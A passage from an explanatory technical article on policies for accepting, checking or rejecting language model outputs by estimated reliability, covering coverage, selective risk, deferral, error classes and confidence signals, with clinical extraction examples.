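# Accepting, checking or rejecting language model outputs by estimated reliability

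## The decision that follows a model's answer

A language model gives an answer whether or not the answer is right, so whoever uses the model has to decide whether to use each output as it stands, check it first, or withhold it. A *routing policy* is a rule for making this decision. Such rules matter most where a model produces more than people can read, as when it extracts facts from medical records or marks schoolwork, and where wrong outputs look much like right ones. The theory behind them began in the 1950s with machines for recognising characters.

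Doctors often type the directions for a drug as free text, so a hospital that wants to know whether its heart failure patients take the recommended dose has to turn that text into numbers. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* (Haaker, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested five programs on this task, including GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o extracted 7,051 daily doses correctly and 179 incorrectly, an error rate of 2.5%. Individual errors can still be large. From "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day", the model extracted 25 mg a day, half the prescribed dose. A hospital that accepts every output would put all 179 wrong doses into its records, with nothing to distinguish them from the right ones.

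Checking everything is inefficient, because a reader would go through about 39 right doses for each wrong one. People are also slow and expensive compared with models. In a different task, determining from admission notes whether a patient had lived in a care facility, human review took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.63 to $0.83 per note, against $0.03 for the model, according to *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*. A line of dosage text is much shorter, but even at fifteen seconds a line, reading all 7,230 extracted doses would take 30 hours, or ten minutes per error if the reader misses none.

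Another program in the same comparison, RxSig, applies fixed text patterns and tags the result as uncertain if any number other than a date is left over. It made only 71 errors but missed roughly 600 doses that it could have extracted. Haaker and colleagues, one of whom wrote RxSig, prefer missed doses to wrong ones because a clinician is more likely to look up a flagged line than to notice a wrong number. They also suggest running RxSig first, using GPT-4o for the lines that RxSig cannot parse, and having a person review what GPT-4o returns.

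Partial checking of this kind helps only if errors are concentrated in identifiable cases, as they are in cancer treatment histories. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a model decided at each change of drugs whether a new line of therapy had begun. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the changes but only 5.4% of the model's errors, while changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of the changes and 34% of the errors.

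### The parts of a router

A router is a system that carries out a routing policy. In *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) built a router for French prescriptions that is simple enough to examine part by part.

A conventional language-processing program that combines a trained tagger with hand-written rules reads a line such as "3 cp le matin" (three tablets in the morning) and outputs a record with fields for the amount, unit and timing.

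The policy acts on the *routing signal*, a score or label that must be available before anyone knows whether the output is correct. Here the signal is a confidence score from a separate set of decision trees. The developers trained these trees on 600 sentences, each paired with the program's record and a human verdict of correct or incorrect.

The signal sorts outputs into *classes*. This router has two: scores of at least 0.8 and scores below 0.8. Classes can also be based on the kind of information alone, because models are much better at some kinds than at others. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) reports how well several models extracted details from patients' own posts, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false ones. The best model scored 0.97 on drug names. Scores on doses ranged from 0.52 to 0.75.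 A router for such posts might reasonably accept the names and check the doses.

The *policy* then gives each class one *action*:

- *Accept*: use or release the output without further checking.
- *Check*: send the output to a costlier test, by a tool, another model or a person, before deciding.
- *Reject*: withhold or discard the output without a costlier test.

Bobkova and colleagues accept the conventional program's record if it scores 0.8 or more. Otherwise they run a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the router releases whichever of the two records has the higher confidence. It never rejects both, even if both score badly. The combination got 91% of the lines right, against 85% for the conventional program and 84% for Gemini alone. It could do better than either because the two fail on different lines. The conventional program missed phrases like "si besoin" (if needed),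 while Gemini changed a dose of two capsules in the morning and evening to two capsules once a day.

The *discovery of whether the output was right* comes last. The French team had expert annotations for its whole test set. A working hospital finds out later, from an audit or a complaint, and usually for only some of the outputs. The reference data can also be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of notes from radiation oncology, manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine reference data did not match the reviewed values. When reference data are off by that much, a measured error rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret.

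### Measuring what a policy lets through

An accuracy of 91% for a whole system leaves out how many outputs needed the second model and how many wrong ones passed without it. Two quantities fill part of the gap. Take *n* outputs. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the policy accepts output *i* without checking and 0 otherwise, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if output *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}$$

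*Coverage* is the share of all outputs that the policy accepts without checking. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those accepted outputs only.

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a decision model, which assigns a probability to each answer on offer and writes no text. On a sample from a public benchmark, its most probable answer was right 81.5% of the time. A policy that accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.9 accepts 56.0% of the model's answers, and 97.4% of those are right. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 560, of which about 15 are wrong. The other 440, which the policy can check or reject, contain about 170 wrong answers and 270 right ones.

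| Measure | Definition | If the policy checks the other 440 | If it rejects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | accepted outputs ÷ all outputs | 56% | 56% |
| Selective risk | wrong accepted outputs ÷ accepted outputs | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| False acceptance rate | wrong accepted outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | about 8% | about 8% |
| False rejection rate | right outputs rejected unchecked ÷ all right outputs | 0% | about 33% |
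| Check rate | outputs sent to the costlier test ÷ all outputs | 44% | 0% |

Coverage and selective risk are the same in both columns, but a third of all the right answers are lost in one of them. A low selective risk alone is therefore not enough to tell which policy produced it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 raises coverage to 68% and selective risk to 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does, how much effort a check takes and how much a lost answer matters.

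A signal's *calibration* is how closely its stated probabilities match the frequency of right outputs. About 80% of outputs scored 0.8 should be right. GLiDE comes close overall, with an average gap of 2.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, though the gap is 7.5 points on knowledge questions. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Scoring every GLiDE answer 0.815 would match the overall accuracy exactly but would not help separate right answers from wrong ones, while halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

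### From the reject option to learning to defer

In December 1957, C. K. Chow published "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions", which Agrawala (1977) later reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In 1970 Chow described an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful patterns and showed how the error rate and the reject rate depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with formulating the problem as minimizing expected loss when the machine may decline a case. In this literature, "reject" covers any case the machine does not decide, including one that a person then takes over, so its meaning is wider than in the list of actions above.

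El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's solutions assume full knowledge of the probabilities involved. They asked what a machine can achieve when it has only a sample to learn from. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions (*f*, *g*), where *f* names a class and *g* determines whether to release the answer. Coverage is the average of *g* over all inputs, and risk is the average loss on the inputs whose answers are released. The formulas above compute coverage and risk on a finite sample.

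They then considered the extreme case of a classifier that must never be wrong. Suppose the data contain no noise and the true rule is one of a finite set of candidates. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and answers only where all of these agree. Since the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer cannot be wrong, and the guaranteed upper limit on refusals shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of training examples *m* grows. This limit can fail when there are infinitely many candidates. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which any learner that ensures zero errors has to refuse every input. Language models work under far messier conditions, so requiring zero errors may leave very few answers to accept.

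Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the framework to trained deep networks by putting a threshold on a confidence score. They had the user set a tolerable error rate instead of Chow's costs, because in many applications nobody can say what the costs are. Their example is an autopilot that hands control of the car back to its driver. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.) At 60% coverage, and counting only the best guess, the error was 10% when the score was the network's largest output value and more than 20% when the score came from the spread across repeated randomised runs. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026),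 in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use the same definitions of coverage and selective risk for language models.

A plain reject option uses only the model's confidence, whereas learning to defer also takes account of who handles the refused cases and how well. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) for this line of work. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reading a certain scan correctly and the doctor on duty has a 60% chance. A confidence cut-off of 0.8 would send the scan to the doctor, lowering the chance of a correct reading. A system that has learned to defer would compare the two chances and leave the scan with the model. The comparison needs data on how the expert does on different kinds of case, which a plain reject option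 doesn't need.

### Deferral, abstention and choosing a model in advance

*Deferral* means handing a case to a person or a stronger model to decide. A check only tests the output and leaves the decision to the policy. *Abstention* means giving no answer, either because the model declines or because the surrounding system withholds the model's output.

Allahyar and colleagues distinguish deferral, which the calling application imposes after the model has run, from abstention, which comes from the model. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the user without an immediate answer. The application can set any threshold for deferral and change it later without retraining the model. To abstain, the model selects an extra option, "I don't know", which it learned to use in training. Allahyar and colleagues set the training targets for this option from the starting model's own confidence on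 knowledge questions. An application can use both methods by accepting any "I don't know" and deferring any other answer whose probability is too low. Its policy still has to specify what happens after an "I don't know", and the model may select that option on questions it would have answered correctly.

Choosing a model before any answer exists is a different decision from judging a finished answer or calling a second model because the first answer looked doubtful. Yang and colleagues train models to read a question and, without attempting it, either keep it or delegate it to a stronger system. This avoids generating a full solution; in one setting the decision took about 151 tokens (word fragments). But the model must decide without the evidence an answer provides. For a small model on mathematics problems, untrained methods that used only the question reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over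 the two choices) of at most 0.57, while scores computed from finished answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. Reinforcement learning raised the score for deciding in advance to 0.80, so training can offset the missing evidence.

### How people check without a policy

Most people who use chatbots have no router and decide for themselves what to verify. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all of them living in Germany or Switzerland. The questions were mostly open and used ChatGPT as the example. Among respondents who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

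The selective group already has something like a routing policy. One participant was more likely to verify an answer the more harm a mistake could do, the less able they were to judge it from their own knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. The last criterion is weak because hallucinations are by definition errors that sound plausible. Another participant followed "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange, but a dose of 25 mg a day does not seem strange to anyone who has not read the prescription. Of the users surveyed, 14% could not say whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

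The 38% is probably too high as an estimate of what people do. It comes from self-reports by people recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, and some who said they always verify also admitted to relying on the model's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on such outputs without verifying their accuracy. No one can calculate coverage or selective risk from these habits, because nobody records which answers went unchecked or why. Several participants asked for each answer to come with a score for how likely it is to be right.

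## Classes of output and the action for each

The French prescription router sorted its outputs into only two classes. Researchers have proposed many finer schemes, but these are not always more useful. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, suggest two tests for labels that describe how a statement relates to its source: whether trained annotators can reliably tell the categories apart, and whether the distinction affects what people do with the statement. For routing, the system must also be able to assign the class before anyone knows whether the output is right.

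### Bands of a single score

The easiest way to divide outputs into classes is by ranges of a confidence score. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, scored fields, such as dates and tax numbers, that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices. About 26% of all the fields were wrong, but 99.1% of those in the highest score band were right, so Kumar proposes processing that band automatically and sending the rest to people. A policy could also use three bands, accepting the top one, checking the middle one and rejecting the bottom one.

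Bands work only if the scores vary enough to separate the outputs. On the same invoices, three common confidence measures, including the model's own rating of its answer, put nearly every field above 0.5. Accepting every field above that cut-off would have let through almost all the errors. A low score also doesn't show why an output is doubtful, so a reviewer does not know where to look.

### Evidence status

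Evidence classes describe whether a source supports or contradicts an output. A common scheme has three: supported, insufficiently supported and contradicted. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines finer classes for sentences in a summary. In the table below, *D* is the source document, *E* is outside knowledge, *s* is the sentence, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Ding and colleagues want programs to handle the explicitly supported sentences and experts to verify the harder ones. The last column goes further than they do by giving one plausible action for each class.

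| Class | Definition | Plausible action |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | Accept |
| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but some part of *s* has no such equivalent | Check the inference |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | Check against an outside source |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not *s* | Correct from the document |
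| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together do not imply it | Delete the sentence |
| Ambiguous | *s* has several readings that fall into different classes | Reword, then classify again |
| No fact | *s* makes no factual statement | Accept |

One summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. The source said only that he had collected six green jackets, so the sentence is true, but checking it against the source requires knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Averaged over the models, about 9% of summary sentences were true but relied on outside knowledge in this way. A router that rejected everything the document does not support would discard these sentences along with the fabricated ones, which made up about 6% of sentences even for GPT-5.

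Evidence status can also be a strong signal for data fields. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports that only 49% of the fields a model filled in from shop receipts were correct. Accuracy was 35 percentage points higher for fields whose value a program could find on the receipt than for the other fields. A value that appears on the receipt can still be wrong, for example when a model enters the subtotal as the total.

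### Type of error

Other schemes sort wrong outputs by type of error. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) has five groups: wrong facts, outdated references, false links between things that merely occur together, reasoning with missing steps, and invented sources or guidelines. *LAAF* (2026) also has five, but they include irrelevant answers and breaches of ethical norms. *LAAF* gives no overall frequency for any type because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions. A hospital that wants to know how often sources are invented therefore has to count its own cases.

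The type of error matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A librarian or a program can look up a suspicious citation in a catalogue, a wrong number needs to be checked against the source again, and an outdated fact needs a newer source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes matching remedies to errors in this way, with human review for errors that remain. However, it tests the corrected output with the same measures that flagged the original, so an error that those measures cannot detect would pass again.

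These types also can't be used for the first sorting, because they describe outputs that someone already believes to be wrong. In *A novel hallucination classification framework*, Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025) argue that type labels would let a system send severe errors to people and choose a targeted repair for other errors. Their experiment found that, in a numerical map of meaning, invented answers were on average further from the reference answers than correct ones were. It did not test routing, and a working router has no reference answers to measure from.

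### Claims that nobody can settle yet

Some outputs cannot be judged right or wrong with any test available today. Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao (2025), in *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, argue that dividing outputs into factual and hallucinatory does not suit medicine, where knowledge keeps changing. They propose three tiers of response: currently verifiable, tentatively examinable and predictive. A drug's licensed maximum dose would presumably belong in the first tier, a claim about a treatment still in trials in the second, and a forecast that a patient will walk unaided within a year in the third.

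An output's tier affects how much a reviewer can check. A reviewer can confirm the maximum dose, but can only judge whether the forecast is reasonable. Sending every forecast to a reviewer to find out whether it is correct would waste effort, so it might be better to release forecasts with their uncertainty stated, or withhold them. An output's tier can also change over time. Once a trial's results are published, a stored answer about the treatment may become verifiable and need sorting again.

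### Correcting an output and trying again

Two further actions lie between accepting and rejecting. *Correcting* means editing the faulty part and keeping the rest, while *trying again* means discarding the output and asking for a new one, perhaps with a reworded question or more information. Either way, the new output has to be classified too, and the policy needs a limit on the number of rounds.

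Correction can damage outputs that were right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, measured this on optimisation problems, where a language model turns a description in words into a mathematical model and then into code. A typical error writes "at most" where the problem requires "at least". Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right before repair, *R* the share of wrong outputs that the repair puts right, and *G* the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. Then

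$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-p)R-pG$$

which is positive only if *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *G*).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 51.2% of the problems right. A single prompt asking it to find and repair errors gave *R* = 7.9% and *G* = 6.6%, which means it fixed about 39 outputs per 1,000 and broke about 34. At those rates, the prompt would break more outputs than it fixed wherever more than about 54% were already right.

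Wu and colleagues' repair program, OPT-Kraken, fixed 29.9% of the wrong outputs and broke none of the right ones. It has 24 error categories, each with rules on the evidence required and the edits permitted. Unresolved doubt alone does not permit an edit, and the original stays unless the new version passes an audit. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the program fixed 36.9% of the wrong outputs and broke 0.6% of the right ones. At those rates, it would break more outputs than it fixed in a class that was already more than about 98% right. The rates would surely differ in a class with other kinds of error, but even this careful repair could lower the accuracy of a class that is already 99% right.

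### When a finer class changes the action

OPT-Kraken's classes are useful because they lead to different edits. If only the code is wrong, the program edits only the code. If the mathematical model has a local error, the program patches that part of the model and the code that depends on it. If a set of variables is missing, it does a full rebuild. When Wu and colleagues replaced these class-specific edits with one general repair, the share of errors fixed fell from 36.9% to 20.6%, although the program flagged the same outputs. The change also removed the limits on editing, so not all of the loss comes from removing the classes.

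In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify a model's errors in a way that is relevant to retrying. They reword a question the model got wrong and ask it again, and about ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*. If it answers none correctly but admits doubt at least once, they class the error as *expressed uncertainty*.

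When two small models answered factual questions, 62% of their errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Rewording is therefore a sensible remedy for illusions, but confabulations probably need an outside source.

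These labels depend on knowing the right answer, so a router cannot assign them to live outputs. A team could label a sample of past errors to learn which remedy is worth adopting. Kim and colleagues also found a simple way to make the classes visible. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", which a router can detect, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

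Other distinctions only add labels. Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for a company's revenue, which the source gave as "total revenue" of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, while another called it "revenue", as if the two terms meant the same thing. An accountant might want to check the second answer. For a reader who wants a rough idea of the company's size, both answers lead to the same action, so the extra label is unnecessary.

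### An accept-or-defer rule for orthopaedic notes

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a score band with evidence status in a single rule. Its classifier reads a clinical note in English, Hindi or Punjabi and picks one of six categories: spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other or unknown. The classifier is a language model that only outputs labels, but the rule would work with any model that returns a label and a score.

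The rule uses three signals:

- The classifier's confidence, *c*, is the probability it gives to its chosen category.
- The evidence status, *e*, comes from comparing the category with a list of symptoms that physicians reviewed. It is supported, insufficient or contradicted.
- The language risk, *r*, is high if the note is in an unexpected script, mixes scripts abnormally, has too much transliteration noise or contains too little evidence in its own language. Otherwise it is low.

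$$\text{accept if } c\ge 0.60,\; e=\text{supported and } r=\text{low; otherwise defer}$$

Ali and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.50 and 0.75 on separate data and chose 0.60 to balance accuracy against the number of deferrals. Deferral sends the note to a person. Insufficient and contradicted evidence lead to the same action, so this rule needs only two evidence classes. The distinction would matter if the policy rejected contradicted diagnoses outright.

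They then applied the full rule and several simpler policies to 5,000 notes. The error counts below follow from the reported rates.

| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 71.5% | about 1,425 |
| Confidence | 75.0% | 80.2% | about 740 |
| Evidence | 72.0% | 82.0% | about 650 |
| Language risk | 70.0% | 83.6% | about 570 |
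| All three signals | 72.3% | 84.4% | about 564 |

The full rule accepted about 135 fewer notes than the confidence policy and let through about 180 fewer errors, so its advantage does not come only from accepting less. The table cannot show how much each signal contributed, because Ali and colleagues configured each policy separately, and they warn against reading the comparison as a test of the components. The full rule even accepted more notes than the evidence policy, which would be impossible with the same settings because the full rule requires all three conditions.

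The rule deferred about 1,385 notes, and about 861 of those predictions were wrong, so a reviewer would find an error in six out of ten deferred notes. A reviewer reading every dose that GPT-4o extracted for the heart failure study would find an error in one out of 40. The rule sorted the notes well, but it still accepted 40% of all the errors, and nearly one in six accepted predictions was wrong. Accuracy among accepted notes was similar across the languages, at 85.4% in English, 84.6% in Hindi and 83.2% in Punjabi.

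The starting accuracy of 71.5% is puzzling, because the same classifier averaged 87.9% on the full test set and a random sample of 5,000 should fall within about one percentage point of that. Chance can't explain the gap, so it is unclear how well the rule would work on all the hospital's notes. Ali and colleagues used past records and did not test what clinicians would do with the deferred cases.

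### Whole answers, claims, fields and steps

All these rates depend on what counts as one output. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each 98% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$$

If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains ten claims, about 18% of answers contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The error rate therefore depends on whether a policy judges claims or whole answers, even when the text is the same. Independence is close to the worst case, in which no answer contains more than one error and 80% of answers are wholly right. If errors cluster in the same answers, up to 98% can be wholly right. To reach 98% with independent errors, each claim would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

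The effect is larger for long documents. Kumar's invoices have up to 55 kinds of field. If an invoice had 55 fields, all in the band where 99.1% of fields are correct, and the errors were independent, the whole invoice would be correct only about 61% of the time. An accounts department that pays from the complete invoice needs to know both figures.

Routing smaller units saves good material because the system can reject one claim and keep the rest. It also requires more decisions, and someone has to split the text. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a claim must keep enough context to make sense alone. For example, nobody can check "it doubles the risk" without knowing what "it" refers to. Data fields avoid this problem because the form fixes the units in advance.

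Reasoning steps are harder to route separately because each depends on earlier ones. In the optimisation problems, code can faithfully translate a mathematical model that has an inequality the wrong way round, so checking the code against the model would not reveal the error. A router should therefore accept a step only if it also accepts the steps it relies on. As Wu and colleagues note, a correct final number does not show that the steps are correct, because a faulty mathematical model can still produce it.

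### When the stakes override the class

Two outputs can be equally reliable and still need different actions. Suppose a program that writes hospital discharge summaries gets the ward name and the drug dose each right 98% of the time, so that it would make 20 errors of each kind in 1,000 summaries. Someone might have to make a phone call to correct a wrong ward name. *CuraView* (2026), which sorts medical errors by clinical risk, puts wrong doses among the three most dangerous types, along with wrong diagnoses and wrong test results. In one of its examples, an aspirin dose of 81 mg is changed to 325 mg. A hospital could reasonably accept the ward names and check every dose, whatever its reliability score.

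A router can identify this kind of class before deciding what to do with an output, unlike the type of error. For example, it can detect that a sentence contains a dose, even when it cannot detect that the dose is wrong. The policy can therefore apply the stakes condition before using the score, or set a stricter cut-off for doses than for ward names.

The same output may need different actions depending on how it is used. A researcher estimating the average dose across thousands of patients may tolerate a 2% error rate, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. A doctor about to renew one patient's prescription from the same record should check the dose first.

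## Confidence signals taken from the model itself

The rule for orthopaedic notes used the classifier's probability for its chosen category as one of its signals. A model that writes text gives a probability to every word fragment, but none of these is the probability that the answer is right. Researchers have tried several substitutes, which differ in how much computation and access to the model they need.

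| Signal | What it measures | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model finds its own wording | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement | The share of repeated answers that match | Several more answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of repeated answers over different meanings | Several more answers, plus comparisons between them | Text only, if it uses simple counts |
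| Probe | A small classifier's reading of the model's internal activations | Almost none after training | The model's internals |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to each. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*_L to a question *q*, two common scores are

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

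One confidence score sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and another averages them. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, while the average corresponds to 0.71 per token. The sum penalises long answers even when they are right, and the average can hide one doubtful token, such as the digit in a dose, among many certain ones.

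These scores need no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that many companies restrict access to them. The scores also depend on wording, so a right answer can score low because there are many ways to phrase it. A wrong answer can score high because it repeats a common misconception.

The text before an answer also affects how useful the answer's token probabilities are as a confidence signal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568, little better than chance, when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models' stated confidence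 scored 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined whether token probabilities or stated confidence did better on average.

The average token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732 between the two prompts, so a cut-off chosen under one would be useless under the other. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction. A team using this signal should measure it under the prompt that produced the answer and choose a new cut-off whenever the prompt changes.

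### Asking the model to verify its answer

Token probabilities can also come from a second question. In self-verification, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true or false. The signal is the probability of "True" as the next token, relative to "False":

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}}+p_{\text{False}}}$$

This requires a second pass over the question and answer, though the model writes almost nothing. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether the extra pass is worthwhile. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions that need reasoning and knowledge, while TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The five models were small, and most date from before 2025. The table shows the results for the best one, Qwen-7B.

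| Questions | Signal | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token score | 0.555 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed token score | 0.753 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token score | 0.593 | 0.444 | 0.392 | under 1% |
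| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.351 | under 1% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed token score | 0.742 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 12% |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B got 39.8% of all the questions wrong. Discarding the fifth of its answers with the lowest average token scores only lowered the error to 36.9%. At the same 80% coverage, self-verification lowered it to 27.1%, or about 78 fewer wrong answers per 800 accepted. The summed token score lowered it to 23.5% without a second pass, but Phalod evaluated it on the answers chosen by summed score, which can differ from those chosen by average score, so some of its lead may come from better answers. With error limited to 10%, however, self-verification accepted 46% of the answers, against 33% for the summed score.

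Self-verification did less well on TruthfulQA, and its results depended on the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, AUROC fell from 0.614 with the average token score to 0.494 with self-verification. For TinyLlama-1.1B it fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so that model tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. Qwen-1.5B scored 0.548 or 0.620, depending on the wording of the verification prompt. Self-verification may have done worse here because a model can detect a reasoning error more easily than a fluent falsehood, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

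### Stated confidence

Asking a model to give a number with its answer, such as a probability from 0 to 100, takes the least extra computation of the methods that work with any model. Older models did this badly. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

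Some newer models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, from GPT-5 Nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude stated probabilities across the whole range, and its answers were right more often when the stated probability was higher.

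Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and placed nearly every answer either near 25% or above 80%. It was also one of the newest models tested, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. Models differed in a similar way in *Certainty robustness* (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence when they were right, while Llama-4-Scout was overconfident on its wrong answers. Small models tend to be worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

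A good result on exam questions may not carry over to a clinic. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to predict which patients would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain in the days after an aneurysm bursts. The model assessed 216 patients at three points in their care, each time giving a probability of the complication and, separately, its confidence in that estimate.

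Mean confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 for right predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for wrong ones. Predictions with a confidence of at least 75 were wrong less often than the rest, but a hospital that accepted them unchecked would still have a selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) of about 25%.

The model's probability of the complication was more informative than its confidence score. It separated patients who developed the complication from those who did not with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, about as well as two intensive care specialists. When Ay and colleagues repeated the assessments for 20 patients, the probabilities hardly changed, while the confidence scores were only moderately reproducible. Forecasts like this might be better routed by the probability itself, since an estimate of 50% already marks a case as doubtful, but Ay and colleagues did not test this.

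Calibration also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two signals that take the least compute, stated confidence and token probabilities, on multiple-choice questions in African languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two signals were about equally well calibrated. A hospital that tested stated confidence only in English could therefore badly misjudge its reliability in other languages.

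There are ways to get more out of stated confidence. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves many answers tied. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the probability of each digit the model could have written after "0." and takes the average:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

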